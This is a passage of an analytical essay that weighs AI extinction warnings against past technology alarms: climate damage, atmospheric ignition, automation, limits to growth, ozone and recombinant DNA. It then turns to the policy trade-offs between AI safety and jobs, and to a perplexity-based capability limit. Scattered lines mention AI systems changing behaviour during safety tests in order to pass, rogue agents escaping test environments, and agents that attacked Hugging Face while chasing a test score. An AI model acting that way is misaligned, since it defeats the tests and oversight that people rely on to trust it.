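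Most of the social cost of carbon comes from the possibility of extreme losses. The pooled answers of all respondents imply about a one-in-four chance that climate change would cut output by at least 20% by 2066. Respondents who were fairly confident in their probabilities gave about the same estimate of the most likely damage as everyone else but thought extreme losses less likely, so the social cost of carbon implied by their answers was only about half as high. They may have known more, or they may have underestimated the chance of surprises.

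Some economists probably came round to the scientists' view between 1994 and 2016, but Nordhaus and Pindyck also surveyed different kinds of economist. Pindyck's had all published on climate change, while most of Nordhaus's had not specialised in the environment. In Nordhaus's survey, the environmental economists' best guess for the damage from 3°C of warming was already half the natural scientists'. In Pindyck's, the economists' best guess for 2066 was about 70% of the scientists'. Part of the apparent dispute between professions was therefore a difference between people who had studied the subject and people who had not.

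Later surveys of specialists fit this account. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) received answers from 738 economists, a third of those it invited. They widely agreed that reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century was likely to be worth the cost.

### Higher estimates, and a retraction

Newer studies follow the same places over time instead of comparing different places. One by Burke and colleagues found that unchecked warming would lower average world income by about 23% by 2100, while another by Kahn and colleagues put the loss at about 7%. Keen and colleagues object that both assume the next 80 years will resemble the past 50, with no tipping points. *Few and not so far between* reports that reviews of the literature have put the loss for the same 3°C of warming anywhere from 1.9% to 17.3%.

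In April 2024 three researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published the most alarming recent estimate of climate damage in *Nature*. They projected a 19% loss of world income by 2049, six times the cost of limiting warming to the Paris targets (original summary in Scimex's *Climate change is set to drop the world's income by 19%*). Central banks used the study widely (Bloomberg, *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors*, 2025). In August 2025 *Nature* published criticism of the study's data and methods. The researchers broadly agreed with the critics, and their revised analysis found smaller damage. They withdrew the paper that December because the changes were too large for a correction, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change, will resubmit* (2025).

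Low estimates have had errors too. Tol's 2009 survey of the literature left out minus signs, among other mistakes, and Nordhaus relied on it for the 2013 version of his damage function. Nordhaus and Moffat (2017), in *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, tried to reproduce Tol's figures and found "a large number of errors". In both cases other researchers could find the mistakes by checking the figures against data and earlier studies, which nobody can do with a p(doom).

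### What carries over to AI

Climate scientists could rely on physics and a long record of measurements. *The Question of Global Warming* (Dyson 2008) notes that carbon dioxide rose from 315 parts per million in 1958 to 385 in 2008. Nordhaus could therefore tell everyone to assume 3°C of warming and ask only about the consequences. AI researchers can measure what models do today but have no comparable theory for predicting a superintelligent system's goals. An economist who doubts a forecast of AI takeover is therefore rejecting much weaker evidence than one who doubted global warming.

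But the physics never settled what 6°C would do to an economy, because no modern society has lived through it. That part of the climate dispute is much closer to the one about AI, since in both the professions differed most about conditions that nobody has experienced. In Nordhaus's survey, the natural scientists and the mainstream group were about 11 percentage points apart at 3°C and 33 points apart at 6°C. Karger and colleagues' AI experts and economists likewise moved further apart on growth when they had to assume rapid AI progress.

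Nordhaus's decision to drop the extreme answers is also a reason to be careful with surveys on AI. Their headline figure is usually a median, which hardly changes however high the most worried people's answers are. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean was more than three times the median. The median shows what a typical researcher thinks, but a government calculating expected losses needs something closer to the mean, unless it has a good reason to distrust the highest answers.

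The economists' best argument about climate, that people can adapt, applies only partly to AI. Farmers can change crops and cities can build sea walls because warming takes decades, and a country that adapts badly can learn from one that does it well. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will have the same chance to adjust. If it improves itself within a year or two, they will have much less time, and they could not adapt at all if it caused extinction.

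## Other contested warnings about technology

People arguing about AI also cite precedents other than climate change. Those who doubt the warnings about AI point to failed forecasts of famine and mass unemployment, while believers cite the ozone layer. Economists were prominent critics of two of the five warnings below, and a cost-benefit analysis strongly supported acting on a third. The disputes over the other two were mostly among scientists.

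### A nuclear fire in the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned his colleagues that an atomic bomb might burn up the atmosphere. Its heat could make hydrogen nuclei in air and water fuse into helium, releasing energy that could set off more fusion (Hackaday, *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire*, 2023). Teller had a clear mechanism but few measurements. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, thought accepting "the slavery of the Nazis" would be better than taking this risk (quoted in Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million. That limit is more than 10,000 times stricter than the 4.9% limit in one of Jones's models of AI.

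Hans Bethe, who led the Manhattan Project's theorists, objected almost at once to the warning that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, which he said was practically impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the full calculation in 1946, a year after the first test, so the people who set off that bomb had relied on earlier and less complete work.

A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy than it loses. Hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes easily. The three physicists therefore compared two rates:

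safety factor = energy lost to radiation / energy gained from nuclear reactions

If the factor is above 1, the fire goes out. Where the three physicists were unsure of a number, they chose the most dangerous value. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react with each other at about 16 times the highest rate anyone had measured for similar reactions. The factor still stayed above 1, but it fell to about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees. Heating a large enough ball of air that much would take more than 1,000 tonnes of fully used nuclear fuel, and the first bomb contained about six kilograms. Another effect would cool the air as the fire spread. Even so, the physicists wanted more research, because the argument was complicated and rested on few experiments. Bethe was less cautious in a 1991 interview, quoted by the forum user undefined314, in which he said Konopinski had shown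 such a fire to be "incredibly impossible".

The project went ahead, and the air did not catch fire in 1945 or in the hundreds of later explosions above ground. But physicists could get such calculations wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would hardly react. The fear about the atmosphere was still easier to dismiss than fears about superintelligence, for which nobody can yet calculate a safety factor, because the physics was well understood and the bombs were far below the dangerous size.

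### Automation and the end of work

On 22 March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about changes in weapons, human rights and work. Its 35 signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner. They warned that computers and self-regulating machines were creating "almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor", in a passage reprinted in Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*. Unemployment had averaged more than 5% every year since 1958, even though the economy was growing. The signers wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

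*Confronting Automation*, by the historian Andrew Meade McGee, describes a growing "automation panic" in the press and among the public. In August 1964 Congress set up a commission to study automation. Only two of its 14 members were economists, according to The New York Review of Books, but one of them was Robert Solow, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on growth.

The commission published *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) in February 1966. It concluded that machines destroy particular jobs but that unemployment depends mainly on total spending:

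growth in output needed to keep unemployment steady ≈ growth in output per worker + growth in the workforce

If output per worker grows by 3% a year and the workforce by 1.5%, spending has to grow enough to buy about 4.5% more output each year. The commission thought that spending had grown too slowly since the 1950s and that the government could fix this. It also recommended public jobs for people who could not find work and a minimum income for families, so it agreed with the memorandum more on policy than on diagnosis.

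Congress had cut taxes in 1964, and spending on the Vietnam War soon added to demand. Unemployment fell from 5.0% in August 1964 to 3.8% when the commission reported (Conversable Economist, 2014), and to about 3.5% by 1969. The memorandum was wrong about the 1960s. But the commission's remedy works only if people can do some of the extra work as cheaply as machines can, a condition that clearly held in 1966 but would not hold if AI could do nearly everything. The failed forecast is a good reason to doubt that today's fall in hiring of young workers is the start of mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason to dismiss Acemoglu's fears about AGI.

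### The limits to growth

A team at MIT, including Donella and Dennis Meadows, wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome. They warned that if trends in population, industry, pollution, food and resource use continued, the world would reach its limits within 100 years. They said the most likely result was a sudden and uncontrollable fall in population and industry. Their evidence was a computer model, based on earlier work by the engineer Jay Forrester, in which these quantities affected each other from year to year.

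In 1973 William Nordhaus, who later modelled climate damage, complained that Forrester had predicted a decline in living standards "without the scantest reference to economic theory or empirical data" (Keen quotes this in the article that Willer submitted to Oregon's legislature). Ugo Bardi, who defends *The Limits to Growth*, says the attack was clearly aimed at that book too. Forrester and two colleagues replied in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974).

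Nordhaus returned to the subject when some of the original team published an update. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, gives a simple way to see what the two sides disagreed about. Natural resources then received about a tenth of world income. If people can replace resources fairly easily with labour, machines or other materials, then

output = constant × resources^0.1

Halving the supply of natural resources would lower output by only about 7% if other inputs can replace them, but by half if nothing can. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model of AI. Economists who dismissed limits to growth in the 1970s and now expect bottlenecks to hold back AI can be consistent only if copper is easier to replace than a human worker.

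When a resource such as copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for alternatives. Nobody pays a market price for polluting the air, and Nordhaus accepted that economists could not promise as good an outcome there. The risk of losing control of AI is an externality, like pollution.

A mistaken warning can do serious harm even if nobody gives up any economic growth. Governments did not try to stop growth because of overpopulation, but fear of it did affect policy. India sterilised millions of people in the 1970s, many of them under pressure. The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* made the fear famous, wanted the United States to help with coercive sterilisation there, according to Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*.

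People still disagree about whether the forecast itself failed. Turner (2008) points out that the MIT team never predicted a collapse before 2000, and found that 30 years of data fitted their main scenario well. But growth mostly continues through those years in that scenario, so almost any optimist's forecast would have fitted too. The 1992 update made a more specific prediction. In its basic scenario, food production per person peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40% over three decades, whereas actual food production per person has risen.

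Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model to match newer data and again got a collapse, this time in the coming decade. According to The Seneca Effect's *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, that version predicted a large slump in the world economy by 2025, but no such slump occurred. A model adjusted after each missed prediction may still turn out right, but each adjustment makes it less useful as a warning.

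### The bet on metal prices

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials he expected to become scarcer. Ehrlich and two partners chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the inflation-adjusted price rose over ten years, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it fell, they would pay him. In October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07, according to Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?*. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) reports that people have often used the result to argue that environmentalists are misguided doomsayers.

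The bet is weak evidence for that, because the winner depends on the decade. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) checked every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. The 1980s were one of his 15 worst periods, and the ten years to 2008 were his best.

Human Progress replied by dividing prices by workers' hourly pay instead of adjusting them for inflation.

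| How to measure the price of the metals | Ten-year periods | Won by Ehrlich | Won by Simon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for inflation, 1900 to 2008 | 99 | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| In hours of work, 1900 to 2019 | 110 | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| In hours of work, without war years | 73 | 30.1% | 69.9% |

Hours of work are a good measure of what people can afford. But wages rise for many reasons, so metals can take less work to buy even while their prices rise faster than those of other goods. Simon and Ehrlich agreed to adjust for inflation, so the first row is closer to their bet.

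Neither side's percentages are very strong evidence, because the 99 periods overlap and cover only about 11 separate decades. In 11 tosses, a fair coin has a more than one-in-four chance of landing heads at least seven times. Lawn (2010) makes a deeper objection in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, that prices show how scarce a metal is compared with other resources, not how much of it is left.

Ehrlich and a colleague later offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends between 1994 and 2004 that included carbon dioxide, temperature and the number of species. Simon refused because he thought these trends had too little to do with human welfare. MacAskill and Moll avoided this problem by agreeing on a measure for their bet on AI and growth.

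### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine then reacts in two steps:

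Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland had evidence from laboratory chemistry but had not seen any ozone disappear.

Manufacturers such as DuPont objected that the warning about CFCs and ozone was only a theory. But others could test it. If it was right, the stratosphere should contain chlorine monoxide (ClO), and researchers found it there within a few years. The US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the warning in 1976, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans from 1978. The case then seemed to weaken, as the academy's estimates of eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984.

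In 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. The standard models had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), before researchers had proved that CFCs caused the loss.

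Some members of the Reagan administration still opposed the treaty. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly preferred that people wear hats and sunglasses. But the Environmental Protection Agency calculated that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. Even if the United States had cut CFCs without other countries, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion for the same cost. Economic analysis and the scientists' warning both supported cutting CFCs, largely because substitutes were within reach and the harm was easy to price.

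Governments later tightened the treaty until almost all CFC production stopped. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. A similar calculation for AI would be much less lopsided, because nobody has a safer substitute that does the same work as a frontier model, and a country that slowed down alone could not count on 40% of the benefits.

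### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and join them to another's. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a relative of human gut bacteria. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he put off the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on the riskiest experiments, although they had no evidence of harm, only a plausible way it could happen.

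About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the call for a pause but now opposed restrictions. Others thought scientists should not set the rules for their own work. The meeting replaced the pause with safety levels matched to the risk of each experiment. For some work, researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976.

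Researchers then tested the fear by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into gut bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice almost never became infected. The institutes began to relax the rules, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. There is no known case of the epidemic people had feared.

Berg and his colleagues paused for only seven months and used later experiments to decide which precautions they still needed. This is encouraging for those who want to slow AI down, but the scientists were a small group who mostly worked at universities and did not have hundreds of billions of dollars invested in going faster. An AI system might also change its behavior during a safety test in order to pass, which their bacteria could not do.

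### How many alarms were false

Critics of regulation often claim that governments act on imaginary dangers. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Tickner collected 88 examples of such claims and checked each one. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken action and there was later good evidence that the danger was not real.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
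|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The ozone layer and global warming are among the 28 real dangers. The other three false alarms were food irradiation, a maize disease, and the swine flu of 1976. The government vaccinated 40 million Americans against swine flu, and some died as a result, but the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still do not think the decision to vaccinate was clearly wrong, since the virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. But officials never properly discussed one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until there were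 clearer signs of an epidemic.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored, but their count does not support this. They began with cases that critics had called false alarms, most of them from four works, so they measured how often those critics were right rather than how often warnings in general are right. Their list would miss warnings that everyone accepted and scares that everyone forgot. The ignored dangers come from an earlier volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose editors picked cases because the warnings had proved right, such as asbestos, which drew a credible warning as early as 1898.

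The verdicts also depend on how a false alarm is defined. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and did harm, but it does not count as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. Counting every unsettled case and every case without government action as a false alarm would raise the total from 4 to 47 of the 88 cases. That is surely too many, since the 47 would include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that injured many women.

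Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that Hansen and his colleagues called risks real without evidence of harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Their list gives him some support, because it counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real danger, although most food safety agencies consider it safe. The Hansen review is good evidence that lists of false alarms contain many real dangers, but it cannot show how likely a new warning is to be right.

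### Why the past gives no base rate

Even a better list would be skewed by which cases people remember. A few months after Simon won his bet, the climate scientist James Hansen won a $100 bet against a sceptic, Hugh Ellsaesser. Hansen had bet on record warmth, and 1990 was the warmest year yet by all three measures they used. Donella Meadows described both bets together, but only the one the optimist won became famous. Anyone who collects well-known warnings will end up with stories that somebody found useful in an argument, including the five here.

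Another difficulty is that a warning can look false because people acted on it. If no harm follows a protective measure, the measure may have worked or the danger may never have been real. Other evidence can sometimes help distinguish the two. For CFCs, researchers can measure chlorine in the stratosphere, and in a 2009 simulation by a team led by NASA, about two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065 without limits on the chemicals. With recombinant DNA, regulators relaxed the rules in steps and still saw no harm, which suggests that the original fear was exaggerated. If companies slow AI development and no disaster follows, people will need similar evidence to know whether the slowdown prevented one.

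Extinction creates a harder problem, because nobody would be left to record it. Everyone who looks back over history will find that humanity has survived every technology so far, however dangerous those technologies were. Philosophers disagree about how far this should lower people's confidence in the record. But even someone who takes the record at face value needs a long one to rule out a moderate risk. If n technologies each have a chance p of causing extinction,

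chance of surviving all of them = (1 − p)^n

If each of five technologies had a 45% chance of destroying humanity, humanity would have a one-in-20 chance of surviving them all. If each had a 5% chance, the median AI researcher's estimate of the risk from AI, it would take 59 technologies to make survival that unlikely.

Most of the thousands of harmless inventions in history, such as the zip fastener, could never have killed everyone. Of the five warnings here, only Teller's was about killing everyone at once. The choice of which technologies to compare with AI largely determines the conclusion. Near misses are more useful evidence than survival alone, because people live to study them. This is one reason to publish details of incidents such as the Hugging Face attack even when nobody is hurt.

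### What set the ozone warning apart

The cases cannot provide a probability, but they do suggest what to look for in a warning.

| Warning | Stated mechanism | Test that could prove it wrong | Agreement beyond the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fire | Yes, and precise | Yes, and the warning failed it | No |
| Mass unemployment | Yes, but it ignored spending | Yes, and the warning failed it | Some, but not from the commission |
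| Limits to growth | Yes, but with little data | Only after decades, and the 1992 forecast failed | Little among economists |
| Ozone | Yes, and precise | Yes, and the warning passed | Yes, eventually including manufacturers |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, but speculative | Yes, and the warning mostly failed | Yes at first, then it faded |

All five warnings came with a plausible mechanism, so a mechanism is not enough to show that a warning is right. Agreement among experts is not enough either, since many biologists shared the fear about recombinant DNA before they had tested it. The ozone warning differed most clearly from the others because it included a prediction that could have failed, and people who had not issued the warning checked it. The agreement that counted most came from companies such as DuPont, which supported limits on CFCs from 1986 even though it made the chemicals.

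Those who warn about AI can explain how the harm would happen, though less precisely than Molina and Rowland could for ozone. Some of their predictions, such as Carlsmith's about AI systems working together, have passed a test. Agreement has spread from a few writers to many AI researchers and some economists, and the companies that build AI share much of the concern. LeCun, Narayanan and many others are unconvinced. The AI warning is in a stronger position than *The Limits to Growth* was after a few years, but a weaker one than the ozone warning was in the late 1970s. This is because chemists could look for chlorine monoxide before much ozone had gone, and nobody has found an equally safe way to test whether people could stop a superintelligent system.

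## Whether the two priorities compete

Even a correct warning can do harm if it draws attention away from something more urgent. Several critics made this charge against the extinction warnings of September 2026. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considered anxiety about AI rational but called the previous ten days of debate "absurd and irresponsible". Albergotti feared that believers would overlook economic and social upheaval. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, accepted that rogue agents could break out of a test environment. He objected to stories in which the agents then design a supervirus, because he thinks such stories are "primarily a vessel for fear" and don't lead to realistic policy. Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over AI, so his own work concerns a present harm.

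*Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that had already made this charge, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

A more careful version of this argument is about what AI safety researchers work on. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) call the field's usual subjects, such as bioweapons and rogue AI, "pressing", but they think the greatest immediate risk may be that people lose their livelihoods and their say over their own work. They cite a study that found online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image work fell by 17% after image generators appeared. They want support for displaced workers and royalties for people whose work trains the models.

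Attention could mean the public's concern, researchers' time, governments' money or lawmakers' effort. The evidence is best for the public's concern.

### What people worry about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they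 would differ in content but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings of *immediate* harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
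| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

These numbers should be negative if existential headlines were a distraction, but only one is. That one falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi allow for the number of tests they ran, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The only clear effect in the table is the rise of 0.18. The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point out of five, but participants still rated immediate harms as more likely.

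The ratings are good evidence that people who read about extinction don't stop caring about bias or jobs. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the charge, because a participant can give every harm a ten, while a newspaper has only one front page and a legislature has limited time. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than the weeks of coverage in September 2026.

A poll taken soon after that coverage is consistent with the experiments. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September, about two weeks after Coxon's resignation. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. If both figures are 80%, at least 60% of adults rated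 both that highly. About half gave promoting innovation the same importance, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. The survey also found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

No earlier poll asked the same questions, so nobody can tell whether concern for workers had declined, but fear of rogue AI had clearly not replaced it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main worry was losing his job, and he brought up *The Terminator* in the same interview.

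There is less evidence on whether present harms distract people from catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that present harms may instead draw attention to it. In their view, campaigns about extinction had not kept people mobilised for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, while concern about AI rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. Coxon's post has since spread widely, which suggests that extinction can also attract attention, though not that it can hold it.

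Some of the best-known people in the dispute worry about both. Hinton, for example, also expects AI to cause "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits" (quoted in O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*).

### The money

Safety research takes very little money from anything else. Grants and public funding for research on preventing AI catastrophes came to about $100 million to $200 million a year, according to rough estimates from 2023 and 2024. Those figures are old, and they leave out most of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. But even if the true total for 2026 were $4 billion, at least twenty times as much, the largest data-centre companies would still be investing $200 for every dollar spent on safety, based on Weldon's figure of $800 billion.

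Whether a government would have to choose between funding safety research and helping workers depends on how much it spends on the research. Karger and colleagues' survey implies that rapid AI progress could eliminate about 10 million American jobs by 2050. Shulman and Thornley's package includes at most $10 billion for AI safety over ten years. Divided among 10 million displaced workers instead, that would give each $100 a year. The $310 billion a year that Jones considers a minimum would give each $31,000 a year, which many could live on. At present levels of spending, the two causes hardly compete for money, but they would at the levels some economists recommend.

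Researchers' time is harder to shift between the two priorities than money is. Someone who studies whether a model has hidden objectives would probably not be good at designing unemployment insurance. But the same person could build tests of whether a model helps workers or replaces them, and Hazra and colleagues reasonably complain that few AI researchers do.

### Policies that serve both aims

Some policies would help against both kinds of harm. If companies had to report serious incidents, regulators might hear of a rogue agent before it attacked anyone, and a hospital could find out that a similar agent was too unreliable to replace its staff.

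Independent tests are useful in the same way. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes tests in which agents try to do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' first papers. This result bears on how close AI is to improving itself and on whether it can take over a skilled job in which nobody can quickly check the answer. It would also help if AI companies published how much of their own research is done by agents. Economists would get an early look at automation in the most exposed workplaces, and safety researchers would get a measure of recursive self-improvement.

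Liability makes companies pay for the harm their products do, which gives AI developers a reason to prevent fraud, hacking and bad medical advice. It does little to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue and a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. It also does little to prevent layoffs, because replacing staff with software is usually legal.

These policies have support from people who disagree about much else. When OpenAI published proposals for the AI economy in April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, welcomed its ideas on auditing and incident reporting, according to Fortune (2026). He also pointed to the industry's lobbying through a political group that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would build on state laws such as California's SB 53, according to the Institute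 for Security and Technology. The main obstacle to these measures therefore seems to be industry lobbying rather than rivalry between people who fear extinction and people who fear unemployment.

### Where people have to choose

Other policies help one cause but hurt another. The table shows roughly where people with different priorities tend to stand, though individuals often differ from their group.

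| Policy | Catastrophe first | Jobs and equality first | Growth first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on capability | For | Often for | Against |
| Slower release of new models | For | Often for | Against |
| Faster adoption of existing models | Divided | Against, unless it helps workers | For |
| Open release of the most capable models | Against | Often for | Often for |

Slowing AI down does not usually set safety against jobs. A slowdown gives more time both to a clerk who might lose her job and to an alignment researcher. Acemoglu, who puts jobs and inequality first, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. People waiting for faster growth or new medicines would lose out, so a slowdown conflicts more with Cochrane's priorities. O'Neill and colleagues would accept that loss, since they don't think rich countries should pursue growth as a goal. They favour AI tools that people direct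 over agents that act alone, which should both protect jobs and make loss of control less likely.

Slower release also has a downside for safety. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, mainly to improve its alignment and the security around it. But people who defend computer networks want the best models as early as possible. Brockman has described a limited "defenders window" in which they can use frontier AI before attackers have anything as good, and OpenAI expects open models to approach today's frontier. A company that holds back for too long would waste some of that time.

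People who fear catastrophe from AI disagree about faster adoption. Wider use of current models funds future ones and makes the economy more dependent on AI, though it doesn't make future models smarter. The effect on workers depends mostly on whether firms use AI to help staff or to replace them.

Open release is the clearest case in which safety and equality conflict. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run it. That reduces the power of a few rich companies, whose secrecy Hazra and colleagues compare to rent-seeking, which means getting richer without producing more. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the company can never take the model back. The risk is small if the model is weak, but it is hard to see how cheaper access could justify releasing a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

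### The proposal for capability limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed the most direct kind of slowdown. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

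As a yardstick they suggest perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. It measures how well a model predicts text:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the word that came next)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

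Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures for loss and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses much of what makes models capable. Companies could easily game it. The limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code.

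OpenAI's scores support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same. A limit at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. More recent models have improved much more on this measure, so a limit would be more restrictive now.

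Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that general ability rose 52% as fast among open models with the same perplexity as among the best open models overall. He doubts anyone can assume the same is true of the leading companies' models, but if it is, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, so that two years of progress would take almost four. In the earlier example of a person earning $50,000, delaying faster growth by two years costs about 2% of income after two decades.

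That is a small loss if the extra time makes AI much safer. But the limit may not improve safety much. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a good result on a test. If companies respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, their models could become harder to trust while looking no more capable on the official measure. A limit that combined perplexity with tests of what finished models can do would be harder to evade. It would also delay more of AI's benefits, so there would still be a choice between safety and growth.

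### Resilience as a third priority

Kapoor and colleagues think both sides of the argument over speed have missed something. They sort views of AI by whether a person takes seriously how much AI could change the world, and whether the person takes seriously the bottlenecks that slow such change. Many heads of AI companies take the potential for change seriously but not the bottlenecks, because they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Some of the industry's fiercest critics do the same, and therefore see slowing the models as the main way to stay safe. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously tend to defend existing jobs and rules against the technology. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and founded a non-profit, STABL, to work on what follows from that.

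Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Even if AI finds promising drugs quickly, clinical trials will still take years. They ask whether trials could be made faster without becoming less safe, a question that enthusiasts miss because they ignore the delay and sceptics miss because they think the delay settles the debate.

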